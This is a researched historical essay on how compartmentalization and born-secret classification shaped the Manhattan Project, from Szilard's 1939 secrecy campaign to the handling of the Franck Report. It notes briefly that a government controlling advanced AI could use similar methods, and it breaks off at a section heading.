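# Compartmentalization and born-secret classification: how secrecy limited what weapons scientists knew and could say

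## How secrecy governs weapons work

Compartmentalization and born-secret classification are two ways that governments, above all the US government, have tried to keep knowledge of nuclear weapons from spreading. Compartmentalization divides a secret project so that each person learns only what their task requires. Born-secret classification, which rests on the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, makes nearly all information about nuclear weapons secret by law from the moment someone thinks of it. Officials aimed both methods at enemies and spies, but in practice the methods also limited how much the scientists who built the weapons understood of the work and what they could do if they came to have doubts. A government that took over the development of the most capable AI systems could use both methods too.

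### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Civilian scientists began the work under government committees. The Army took charge on 17 June 1942 and ran the project until 1947, when a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over. The project cost about $2 billion.

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus with neutrons, a process that physicists named fission. By the following spring laboratories in New York and Paris had found that each fission releases a few neutrons. If enough of these split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction, which can run steadily in a reactor or all at once in a bomb. A bomb requires either uranium-235, a rare form of the metal that engineers must separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, an element that reactors make.

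The Manhattan Project divided its work among several main sites. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago developed reactors, and Enrico Fermi, a refugee from Fascist Italy, achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction there on 2 December 1942. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235; Hanford, Washington, produced plutonium; and Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

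General Leslie Groves commanded the Manhattan Project and, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), was the only person who knew all of it. The physicist Arthur Compton directed the Metallurgical Laboratory, and J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, worked in Chicago and had no one under his command. He had been the first to ask for secrecy, but by 1945 he was among its angriest critics.

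### Classification, clearance and need to know

Classified information is information that a government has marked with a grade of secrecy and may share only with people it has approved. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes the four grades in the Manhattan Project's security manual of November 1945: Top Secret, Secret, Confidential and Restricted. The Restricted grade covered even "relatively unimportant administrative matters". Declassification is the official decision to remove the marking.

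A clearance is the government's permission to receive classified information. The government grants it after a background investigation and can revoke it. During the war the FBI conducted these investigations, which often took several weeks per person and sometimes included interviews with relatives and former employers. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person must also have a work-related reason to see a particular secret. When managers apply this rule strictly, the result is compartmentalization.

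Secrecy rules can limit what a person knows, whom they can address inside government, and what they can say in public. These limits are worth distinguishing because a person can escape one and still be subject to another.

Secrecy limited what people on weapons projects knew and whom they could tell. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, read British reports that spies had obtained but was not allowed to share them with the other scientists, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. In the United States, construction workers at Hanford also knew little about the project. Manhattan Project workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and a worried employee had no committee of Congress to turn to because congressional leaders had agreed to fund the project without legislative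 oversight. Even Oppenheimer, who ran a laboratory and had a personal letter from President Roosevelt about the importance of its work, could not tell a newspaper what he did there.

### Szilard's campaign of 1939

Atomic secrecy began before the Army was involved. Most of what follows comes from *Scientists with a secret* (1976), in which Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, used the private papers of the people involved to reconstruct how the secrecy began.

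Szilard feared his idea of a nuclear chain reaction from the start. In the mid-1930s, while living in England, he patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists thought the chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions Szilard then had in mind. They also found the idea of secret science alien.

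Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939 and went to Fermi, then at Columbia University, to urge him to keep fission work quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He had concluded that a fission would probably release too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard wrote in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought they should assume the worst and take precautions.

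On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the strongest French group, that it might become necessary to stop publishing, and that he would receive a cable if so. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and the French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea. In March they published in *Nature* the finding that fission releases neutrons.

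The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and they sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he deferred to the majority and asked the journal to wait.

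Szilard's circle cabled a plan to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date of receipt to protect each author's claim to priority but wait to print the papers until the danger had passed. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the Danish theorist, doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he went along.

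Joliot-Curie refused to join the secrecy pact in early April. He disliked secrecy in principle, and his team also had practical reasons. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. They needed to publish first to get money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than any bomb. They also had an American news release that wrongly claimed the Washington group had already made the French team's discovery, so the secret seemed to be out. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project, instead attributes the refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*. Both accounts probably refer to the same work, since the Washington group published there too.

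After the French declined to join the secrecy effort, Columbia released its own papers. On 22 April *Nature* printed a second French note, which reported between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The note convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. One British physicist warned his government, and three scientists in Germany wrote to the authorities in Berlin. Weart judges that the secrecy effort came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously, but this seems to overstate how close it came. Germans had discovered fission, the release of neutrons was in print by March, and Joliot-Curie's team had good reason to doubt that manuscripts could pass around four countries without a leak.

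### Breit's committee and the withheld papers

When war broke out in September 1939, French, British and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the government's uranium committee to act, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing, since unpublished discoveries would not help their careers. The committee took no action. In April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer told the physicists to censor themselves as they thought necessary.

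Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a long set of reactor calculations and asked the editor not to print them. He next proposed to keep secret a measurement by Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson, who had found that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs such a material as a moderator, to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper at the proposal, and George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, finally asked him to comply.

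In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to hold the paper back. But in mid-June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of Turner's process without recognising its connection to fission. Protests came from as far away as Britain.

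Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, devised the procedure that closed the gap. Smyth dates his proposal to a meeting of the National Research Council in April 1940. Weart and Quist put the start of the system in early June, and the two dates can both be right if the committee took some weeks to set up. Breit wrote to the editors of scientific journals and asked them to send him any paper on fission before they printed it. His committee passed each paper around by mail, then returned harmless ones to the journal and sent sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers, with the promise of eventual publication under the original date. Within weeks, American fission research had disappeared from print without any official order.

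The papers that announced the discovery of plutonium were also withheld. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) traces their history through the journal's files. Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues submitted the first report in January 1941, and a second followed in March. Both came from a batch of 18 withheld items and appeared in April 1946. Before printing them, the editor asked Richard Tolman, who had just led the Manhattan Project's committee on declassification, whether he could. Tolman replied that an article was its author's property and that neither author nor editor had "any legal obligation to consult with anyone". He still advised consulting, as a matter of prudence, and mentioned the Espionage Act. The Atomic Energy Act became law four months after the papers appeared, and the question was no longer only one of prudence for physicists.

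### What the silence did abroad

For decades historians thought that the decision not to publish Fermi's graphite measurement had done Germany great harm. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and got a discouraging result, and German scientists turned to heavy water, a moderator they never had enough of. Weart suggested that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist makes a similar case, and *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of the wartime reactor programmes, still treats Bothe's measurement as the turning point.

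Park, Herzele and Koeth re-examined the German reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) and reached a different conclusion. Bothe measured how far neutrons travel through graphite, the diffusion length *L*, and calculated the absorption σₐ from the formula σₐ = 1/(3*N*²σₛ*L*²), where *N* is the density of atoms and σₛ is carbon's tendency to scatter neutrons. His value for σₛ was about a fifth too low, so he got an absorption of 9.2 millibarns (the unit for such probabilities) instead of about 7.7. The Americans used nearly the same wrong value. The larger problem was that Bothe's graphite contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, a strong neutron absorber, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 in the American grades.

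A German colleague, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron in the graphite within months. The German army's review of February 1942 noted his finding but still rejected graphite, because purer material was practically impossible to make. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and its steelworks were short of every kind of coke. The Americans were lucky to find an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania. On this evidence, the Germans would have learned little from Fermi's paper that Hanle did not tell them in 1941, and it could not have solved their coke shortage. Publication might have led them to look for purer graphite a year earlier, and that is about the most that secrecy can now be said to have prevented.

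German secrecy may also have done some damage. The army office in charge circulated reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's finding directly, though Park and colleagues do not say that the policy was the reason. American silence also left friendly scientists uninformed, and the British, following French refugees, continued to regard carbon as an unlikely choice.

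The physicists also could not hide that they were withholding research. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" and added that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed that papers on nuclear physics had vanished from American journals. He concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

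There is little evidence that this letter started the Soviet bomb project, though popular accounts sometimes say it did. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. In a 2018 interview with the same museum, Holloway traced Stalin's decision to resume uranium research to espionage. A British report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941 but went unused, partly because the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Word of German work followed, and Stalin signed the order on 28 September 1942. Holloway said that Soviet physicists also used openly published research. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published a method for calculating critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain an explosive chain reaction, after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists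 used it to work out that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235.

Early in 1942 Breit took charge of research on fast neutrons, which dealt with the physics of the explosion itself, at the Metallurgical Laboratory. Quist judges that Breit's secretiveness about this subject probably helped delay the American bomb significantly. Breit resigned in May, partly because he thought the laboratory was too lax about security. Oppenheimer took over his work, and the Army assumed control of the project a month later.

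## Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project

Civilians introduced compartmentalization two years before the Army took charge, though many scientists blamed the Army for it after the war. In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a body of scientists and officers meant to bring new science to the military. Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution, chaired it, and James Conant, president of Harvard, was a member. The government's uranium committee became part of the NDRC.

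Quist traces the secrecy rules to the NDRC's need for military trust. Many officers were sceptical of the arrangement, and the committee wanted to show them that academics could keep secrets. Its members swore an oath of allegiance, its chief investigators signed secrecy pledges, and it followed the stricter procedure where the Army's and Navy's conflicted. It also made compartmentalization a rule. The committee's secretary later thought such rigid division had been unnecessary, although he believed it had made the armed services more willing to share their secrets early on.

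The rule affected uranium research at once. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), his notes for a talk with the NDRC's former chairman, Szilard dated the ban on free exchange between research groups to the autumn of 1940. In a draft letter to Compton in January 1942, he complained that neither he nor Fermi had clearance for all of the uranium work. He later told a Senate committee that the Army was, if anything, easier to deal with than the NDRC, because the Army feared only Congress while the NDRC feared both Congress and the Army. Groves testified in 1954 that he had never dealt with security in the Army before this project. Quist concludes that Groves enforced, and perhaps tightened, rules he had inherited.

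### How the Army applied the rules

The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, describes the Army's two rules on access. The first was need to know, and the second limited people to as much of the information as their job required, so an engineer who needed one drawing was not entitled to the rest of the set. Under the regulations, managers also had to organise employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work.

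The civilians had applied compartmentalization mainly to research, and the Army extended it to factories and suppliers. Officials broke up the blueprints of the production plants and distributed the pieces so that no one could infer much about the whole. Suppliers were not allowed to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several companies to hide what the materials were for. At the Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium with magnets, officials gave workers a plausible but misleading account of the process and its product.

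The main sites were far apart, and the Army used written agreements to control what information passed between them. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed that Chicago and Los Alamos would exchange only information that benefited the work at both laboratories. Only people named in the agreement could take part, and only through formal reports, secret letters, visits and conferences. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. The agreement barred any exchange about production reactors, weapons or the timing of developments, so most scientists in Chicago had no authorised way to find out from Los Alamos when a bomb might be ready.

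Anyone who wanted to share something outside the agreement had to ask Groves or his district engineer. Tolman, then Groves's scientific adviser, worried that it might be too strict, and within weeks Oppenheimer and Teller were troubled by how little contact the terms allowed.

Groves applied the same rules to Congress. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming financial year, too much to hide in the Army's general budget. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall briefed three leaders of the House in February, and four senators heard a similar account in June. Most other members voted for the money without knowing what it was for. In February 1945 one member, Albert Engel of Michigan, objected and demanded to see the plants. Stimson persuaded him to drop his objections in return for a later visit, and in May Engel and four colleagues spent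 two days at Oak Ridge.

Groves backed up the rules with surveillance. From 1943 he had undercover agents in offices, laboratories and plants, and permanent squads followed suspects while posing as hotel clerks, painters or gamblers. Oppenheimer, Compton and Fermi had bodyguards almost continuously. A security officer suspected Oppenheimer of communist ties and recommended that his bodyguards also monitor him. Agents also watched Niels Bohr, who worked at Los Alamos under the name Nicholas Baker. *Bohr's Safety*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, includes a February 1944 report that shows how hard they found this.

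Most of the leaks that agents investigated seem to have been careless talk. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Aftergood, 2014) cites the project's declassified official history, which records more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. An employee who had talked usually received a reprimand, a reminder of the Espionage Act and a warning. In 1943 agents investigated several southern clergymen who had preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

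### Groves's reasons

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". If each worker knew only one part of the project, a spy or a careless talker could give away only that part.

Groves believed that compartmentalization made the project faster as well as more secure. At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's clearance, he testified that he had kept even the heads of laboratories from seeing the whole project because otherwise "they would never do their own job". He said there was too much of scientific interest, and they would have gone "frittering from one thing to another".

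Groves may also have used secrecy to keep outsiders from interfering. Quist sees a sign of this in the memoirs of Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Nichols recalled telling the Secretary of the Air Force in 1950 that nobody could set up another Manhattan Project in peacetime, because nobody could impose the secrecy needed "to avoid interference with any such command". This is only one remark, published more than thirty years later, but it fits the Army's treatment of Congress. British officials also found that the Americans used compartmentalization as a convenient excuse for withholding information from them.

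### Szilard and Groves in Chicago

Szilard worked on whatever he thought the project needed, which was what Groves wanted to prevent. On 3 September 1942 Szilard sent Compton several memoranda, including one on secrecy and one on the shortage of pure uranium metal for the Chicago reactor. In the uranium memorandum he admitted that he had "slightly over-stepped" his authority by asking a beryllium company, on a hunch, to try making uranium by its own process. According to his 1944 notes, the first tests produced pure metal, and a professor working for the project developed the method until it yielded two tons a day.

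Secrecy also restricted Szilard's own research. In an undated draft to Compton from about this time, he wrote that he had never been definitely cleared for the work he was doing. He could not discuss one method of setting off an explosion with Teller or Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian who worked on reactor design in Chicago, although he had proposed the method himself. He added that he had "a rather mixed feeling" about creating the bomb, since none of them could know who would use it or against whom.

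Conant warned Groves about Szilard before Groves met him. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves’s Interview*, recorded in 1965, Groves recalled Conant saying that Szilard wanted scientists to run the project and resented Conant and Bush because they were not nuclear physicists. Conant expected Szilard to resent a general even more.

The conflict reached a crisis in October 1942. On the 22nd, Compton told Szilard that engineers would take responsibility for designing the production reactors, and that he hoped to relieve Szilard of the laboratory's technological division soon. Compton also tried to move him out of the Chicago project, and feared that he might quit. On 28 October, Groves drafted a letter to the Attorney General in the name of the Secretary of War. *The Plot Against Leo Szilard* (2015) includes the text of the letter, which called Szilard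 an "enemy alien", meaning a citizen of a country at war with the United States, and asked for his arrest and internment "for the duration of the war".

Groves never sent the letter. Szilard and Compton reached an agreement, and OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history page, credits a hasty telegram from Compton with stopping it.

Szilard stayed in Chicago with little influence, and agents continued to follow him. In June 1943 an intelligence officer reported that he was fond of delicacies and often shopped in delicatessens, as Spartacus Educational's *Leo Szilard* records. Groves was still asking a British official for information about him in July 1945, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*.

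Not all of this hostility was about secrecy. Groves told his interviewer that Szilard was "a distinct menace to our success", largely because of his hold over Wigner. Groves would take the Chicago scientists to lunch to build goodwill, then hear that Szilard had gone to Wigner's room soon afterwards and undone it. John Manley, who knew Szilard in Chicago before helping to run Los Alamos, was fonder of him. But he said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Manley’s Interview (1965)* that nobody in their right mind would have put Szilard in charge of anything.

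Groves and Szilard also disagreed about how to organise research, as the choice of a cooling system for the plutonium reactors shows. On his first visit to Chicago, Groves found four or five proposals and rejected all but two within an hour, with helium gas as the favourite. According to Szilard's notes, Wigner had only one engineer for his water-cooled design, and in September 1942 the laboratory received a directive to stop developing systems that could not yield plutonium by the spring of 1944. Szilard wrote that the water-cooled design would not have been available if people had obeyed the directive.

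Early in 1943 Du Pont, the chemical company that built Hanford, switched from helium to water cooling. Groves acknowledged the change and attributed it to problems with helium. If Szilard was right about the disobedience, Hanford's design came from people who had worked outside their assigned tasks.

In March 1944 Szilard told Compton that nobody could complain if directives governed 90 per cent of the staff's efforts, as long as they left the rest alone. As an example, he said he had asked the previous November whether beryllium could withstand a liquid metal coolant. A colleague could not assign anyone to investigate, because the directives required everyone to concentrate on water cooling.

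Szilard's notes for Bush also described how compartmentalization weakened the scientists as advisers. Because they could not properly discuss the project with one another, they found it hard to form sound opinions. Even when they agreed, they could not put collective recommendations on record and had no regular way to send them to the people in charge. After a reorganisation at the end of 1941, for example, the scientists agreed unanimously that Compton needed the authority to buy his own materials. No one recorded this view or sent it to Bush, who learned of the problem gradually from separate conversations with Szilard and two others. Szilard was not a neutral witness, but this complaint did not depend on his being right about reactors.

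### Open meetings at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos more openly. Manley recalled weekly evening meetings where, by his estimate, about 400 people heard colleagues report on their progress and could ask questions or suggest ideas. Newcomers attended lectures, mostly by the physicist Robert Serber, on the problems of building the bomb. Division leaders and consultants still decided policy in smaller meetings. According to Manley, Groves trusted Oppenheimer and left the science to him, while Oppenheimer shielded the staff from some of Groves's ideas about running the laboratory.

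This openness ended at the laboratory's boundary. The Army censored the mail, and the restrictions on contact with Chicago remained. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left after a month because he found the security policy depressing. He compared working under it to doing a difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

Even Oppenheimer sometimes had to wait for information about his own work. Before the bombing of Hiroshima, he sent Manley to Washington to telephone him with the result. Groves's office had the news by about seven in the evening, but Groves would not allow the call because he wanted President Truman to announce it first. When Manley reached Oppenheimer at eleven the next morning, Oppenheimer was already hearing the news on the radio.

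### What compartmentalization cost

Szilard made the boldest claim about the harm done by compartmentalization when he testified to the Senate committee in December 1945. He blamed it for the Americans' failure to realise that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. They should have known this in the autumn of 1940, he said, but learned it only in mid-1941 from British physicists, who were free to talk to one another. He thought the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier, before the invasion of Europe.

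At Columbia, Szilard and Fermi studied fission while the chemist Harold Urey worked on separating uranium isotopes. The secrecy rules of 1940 reduced contact between the two groups. In notes from 1944, Szilard wrote that his group therefore failed to see that separated uranium-235 would make a small bomb possible, although it had already made the necessary measurements.

This explanation is plausible, but the estimate of eighteen months is much weaker. In his notes, Szilard also blamed a lack of money until the end of 1941 and failed attempts to bring in industrial firms. Recognizing earlier that the bomb was feasible might have brought in more money, but there is no way to know how much time that would have saved. Part of the delay came after the British had done their work. Quist notes that Lyman Briggs, the secretive chairman of the uranium committee, failed to pass on an early draft of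 their 1941 report. Peierls's method for calculating critical mass was also already in print, so the Columbia physicists did not need another group's secrets to start on the problem.

Szilard's account of how scientists got round the rules is more reliable. Men from other sites would drop into his office and tell him things he was not supposed to know, asking only that he not reveal his source to the Army. He said that everyone obeyed at first because they did not realise how much damage the rules did. Later they broke them on purpose because "we would rather violate rules than slow down our work".

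Szilard's main example of the effects of compartmentalization was the thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Thermal diffusion partly separates the isotopes of uranium by placing a liquid uranium compound between a hot surface and a cold one. The Navy had been developing the method since before 1942, and by December of that year Groves knew that the Navy had a pilot plant. The Manhattan Project showed no interest until June 1944. Szilard testified that at least two scientists had broken the rules to pass on information about the Navy's work. Oppenheimer's laboratory then officially requested the information it already had, and Oppenheimer recommended the method to Groves. The Navy's researchers had also asked the project for information, but Briggs, who was supposed to handle their requests, apparently gave them none.

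Compartmentalization kept scientists who might have argued for using the Navy's plant from learning about it. But it does not fully explain this delay, since Groves had known of the plant for eighteen months. According to Szilard, an Army representative told senators that the Oak Ridge plant had shortened the war by a week. If so, an earlier start might have shortened it further.

Urey also told the senators about a possible danger of compartmentalization at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, which handled solutions of highly enriched uranium. Too much of such a solution in one place can start a chain reaction. Urey said the staff learned this only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit before they had produced any of the solutions. But J. M. Googin told Quist in 1988 that the staff already knew about the risk and had designed their equipment accordingly. The visitor did persuade them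 to adopt a larger safety margin, although later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe. Quist also cites the physicist Richard Feynman's memoirs for a different view. Because these accounts conflict, the incident is poor evidence that compartmentalization nearly caused an accident.

People less combative than Szilard also thought the rules went too far. In December 1942 Compton suggested exempting more senior people from the rules. British visitors that winter thought the restrictions already made efficient work impossible, and were surprised to learn that Groves planned more. James Franck, a German-born physicist at Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but said the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

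Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, observed that histories of the bomb had emphasized the scientists' brilliance, especially at Los Alamos, whereas Groves understood that their work was one of many critical components. If so, lost time in a laboratory mattered only where it delayed the whole project. Groves testified in November 1945 that the hardest task had been obtaining the uranium or plutonium, not building the bomb once the material was available. By that standard, the neglect of thermal diffusion may have harmed the project more than most of the restrictions on conversation among physicists did.

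Groves's claim that compartmentalization made people more efficient is no better supported than Szilard's claim that it delayed the bomb by eighteen months. Groves feared that people who knew too much would neglect their own jobs, yet Los Alamos, where scientists talked most freely, designed and built the weapons in less than three years. Los Alamos also had an unusually talented staff and a single purpose, which may help explain its speed.

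### What the spies obtained

Project leaders found no evidence of German or Japanese espionage during the war. This may not be good evidence that compartmentalization worked, because they also found no sign that either country had seriously tried to spy on the project.

The Soviet Union, an ally, spied on the project under the code name ENORMOZ. According to OSTI, American agents detected and foiled many of the early Soviet approaches. In February 1943 they discovered that employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing on information. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless jobs where it could watch them.

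In Chicago, a Soviet agent collected considerable technical information from the Metallurgical Laboratory before the FBI identified him in April 1944. One of the employees the laboratory then dismissed was a reserve officer. The Army sent him to northern Canada, where security officers found highly classified material in his luggage. He was probably Clarence Hiskey, the chemist whom Klehr and Haynes describe in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* as a Soviet source. In both cities, investigation and surveillance exposed the spies, while compartmentalization could at most have limited the information they could pass on.

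The most damaging espionage took place at Los Alamos, and the Army did not discover it until after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came with the British team, gave the Soviet Union technical knowledge, much of which he had acquired there. He remained free until 1950. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the laboratory, also passed on secrets.

Fuchs and Hall had clearances and worked on the bomb, so the need-to-know rule entitled them to the secrets their work required. The rule could have reduced the damage only by limiting what they learned beyond their own tasks, and Los Alamos had relaxed that limit. Oppenheimer's openness may therefore have made the losses worse, as a defender of Groves could argue. But the bomb was being designed at Los Alamos, so Soviet intelligence would have had most to gain there under any rules. A physicist working on the design would also have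 known a good deal of it without attending general meetings.

The project's existence was hardly a secret among American physicists. In December 1945, Oppenheimer told the Senate committee he thought every physicist in the country had known a year earlier what Los Alamos was doing. Even the *Minerals Yearbook* for 1943 stated that physics laboratories had used most of that year's uranium for research on isotopes as a source of energy. Compartmentalization was more effective against people who could not guess the project's purpose, including most members of Congress and most of the project's own workers. Many of them did not learn until August 1945 what they had funded or helped to build.

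## How the Franck Report and the Szilard petition were routed and held

In June 1945, the scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory knew that they had helped make an atomic bomb, but not that a committee in Washington had already recommended dropping it on Japan without warning.

Stimson set up the Interim Committee after President Roosevelt died on 12 April. Its members included Bush, Conant, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, the physicist Karl Compton (Arthur's brother) and James Byrnes, whom President Truman had chosen as his next secretary of state. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, advised it as its Scientific Panel. Byers (2002) writes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that the committee was called "Interim" because Congress did not know about it.

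On 1 June the committee agreed with Byrnes that the Army should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Its members had already discussed a demonstration. *The Manhattan Project*, a general history, says they feared that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. Stimson took the recommendation to Truman on 6 June.

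The Panel's members were allowed to tell their colleagues that the committee existed. Arthur Compton told his senior staff in Chicago, but Byers thinks he left out what the committee was going to advise. *The Franck Report* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) states that he reported the recommendation itself. Letters among Szilard's papers fit Byers's version better. On 6 June a group of project scientists wrote to the committee's chairman, misnaming it the "Committee on Nucleonics", to suggest adding Urey to the Panel. On 11 June nineteen Chicago scientists, including Szilard, Franck and Wigner, made a similar case for Urey to Stimson. They would hardly have lobbied over the membership of an advisory panel if they had known that the committee had settled the main question ten days earlier.

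The Chicago scientists knew even less about the war. According to OSTI, Groves and his aide, General Thomas Farrell, ran the group that chose the targets. *Minutes of Meetings Held at the White House on Monday June 18* (1945), published by Teaching American History, records Truman and his advisers discussing the invasion of Japan. The landings were planned for 1 November, though some American commanders believed that blockade and bombing could force a surrender without them. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's diplomatic cables through the Magic programme, and the National Security Archive has published summaries then marked "Top Secret Ultra". The scientists had access to none of this. They could consider how the bomb would affect the postwar world, but they had little means of judging how close Japan was to surrender.

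### The Franck Report

People in Chicago had started discussing the bomb's consequences in 1944, after the laboratory had solved most of its own problems. According to Byers, the Army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes, but they organised seminars anyway. One of them, the physicist John Simpson, recalled in 1981 that security had kept his group from learning that Franck, Szilard and other senior people were already working on the same questions.

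In June 1945 Franck chaired a Committee on Political and Social Problems. Its other members were Szilard, Seaborg, the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch, the physicists Donald Hughes and J. C. Stearns, and the physician J. J. Nickson. Rabinowitch wrote most of the report, which the committee finished on 11 June.

The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly on the bomb. Within ten years, other countries might have bombs weighing less than a ton, each able to destroy more than ten square miles of a city. America would be unusually exposed because its population and industry were concentrated in a few large urban areas. Unless it dispersed its cities, its only effective protection was an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. A surprise attack on Japan would make that agreement harder to reach, because other countries would be slow to trust a nation that had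 secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. The report therefore urged the government to reveal the bomb through a demonstration in an uninhabited area.

The Franck Report advised the government to weigh even a demonstration carefully if an agreement looked unlikely, because a demonstration would start the arms race early. The report predicted that the United States would have a large stockpile in five or six years, once it could turn thorium and common uranium into bomb material, and argued that the country would gain by postponing the race until then. This argument was strategic and did not depend on sympathy for Japan.

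Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with one of Stimson's assistants. In an attached memorandum, Arthur Compton complained that the report ignored the lives the bomb would probably save and the danger that, unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have "no adequate warning" about the next. Byers says the report mentioned both points, and she suspects Compton wanted to weaken its effect. Compton assured Stimson that the Panel, of which he was a member, would consider the report and respond within days.

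The Panel replied on 16 June in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). Its members recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it and inviting their suggestions for cooperation. They reported that scientists disagreed about its first use, and placed themselves closer to those who wanted to save American lives by using it at once. They could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They also said they had no "special competence" in political or military problems.

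On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the Panel and confirmed its earlier advice that the Army should attack without warning and that the target should be a war plant or military installation with other buildings around it. The committee adopted only part of the Panel's proposal about the allies, recommending that Truman mention to the Soviet Union at the coming Potsdam conference that the United States was preparing to use a new weapon.

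The Panel had considered the case for a demonstration and rejected it. Stimson may never have seen the Franck Report. If he relied on the Panel's summary, he read that some scientists feared for America's position in future negotiations, but nothing about other countries having bombs within ten years or the vulnerability of American cities. The lie that Stimson was away prevented a meeting at which Franck could have made those points himself.

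Rabinowitch later remembered feeling that the scientists were behind "a kind of soundproof wall" and that they could write to Washington or go there but never get a reaction. Officials there had in fact reacted within ten days, but his account gives no sign that anyone told the scientists.

### Two drafts of a petition

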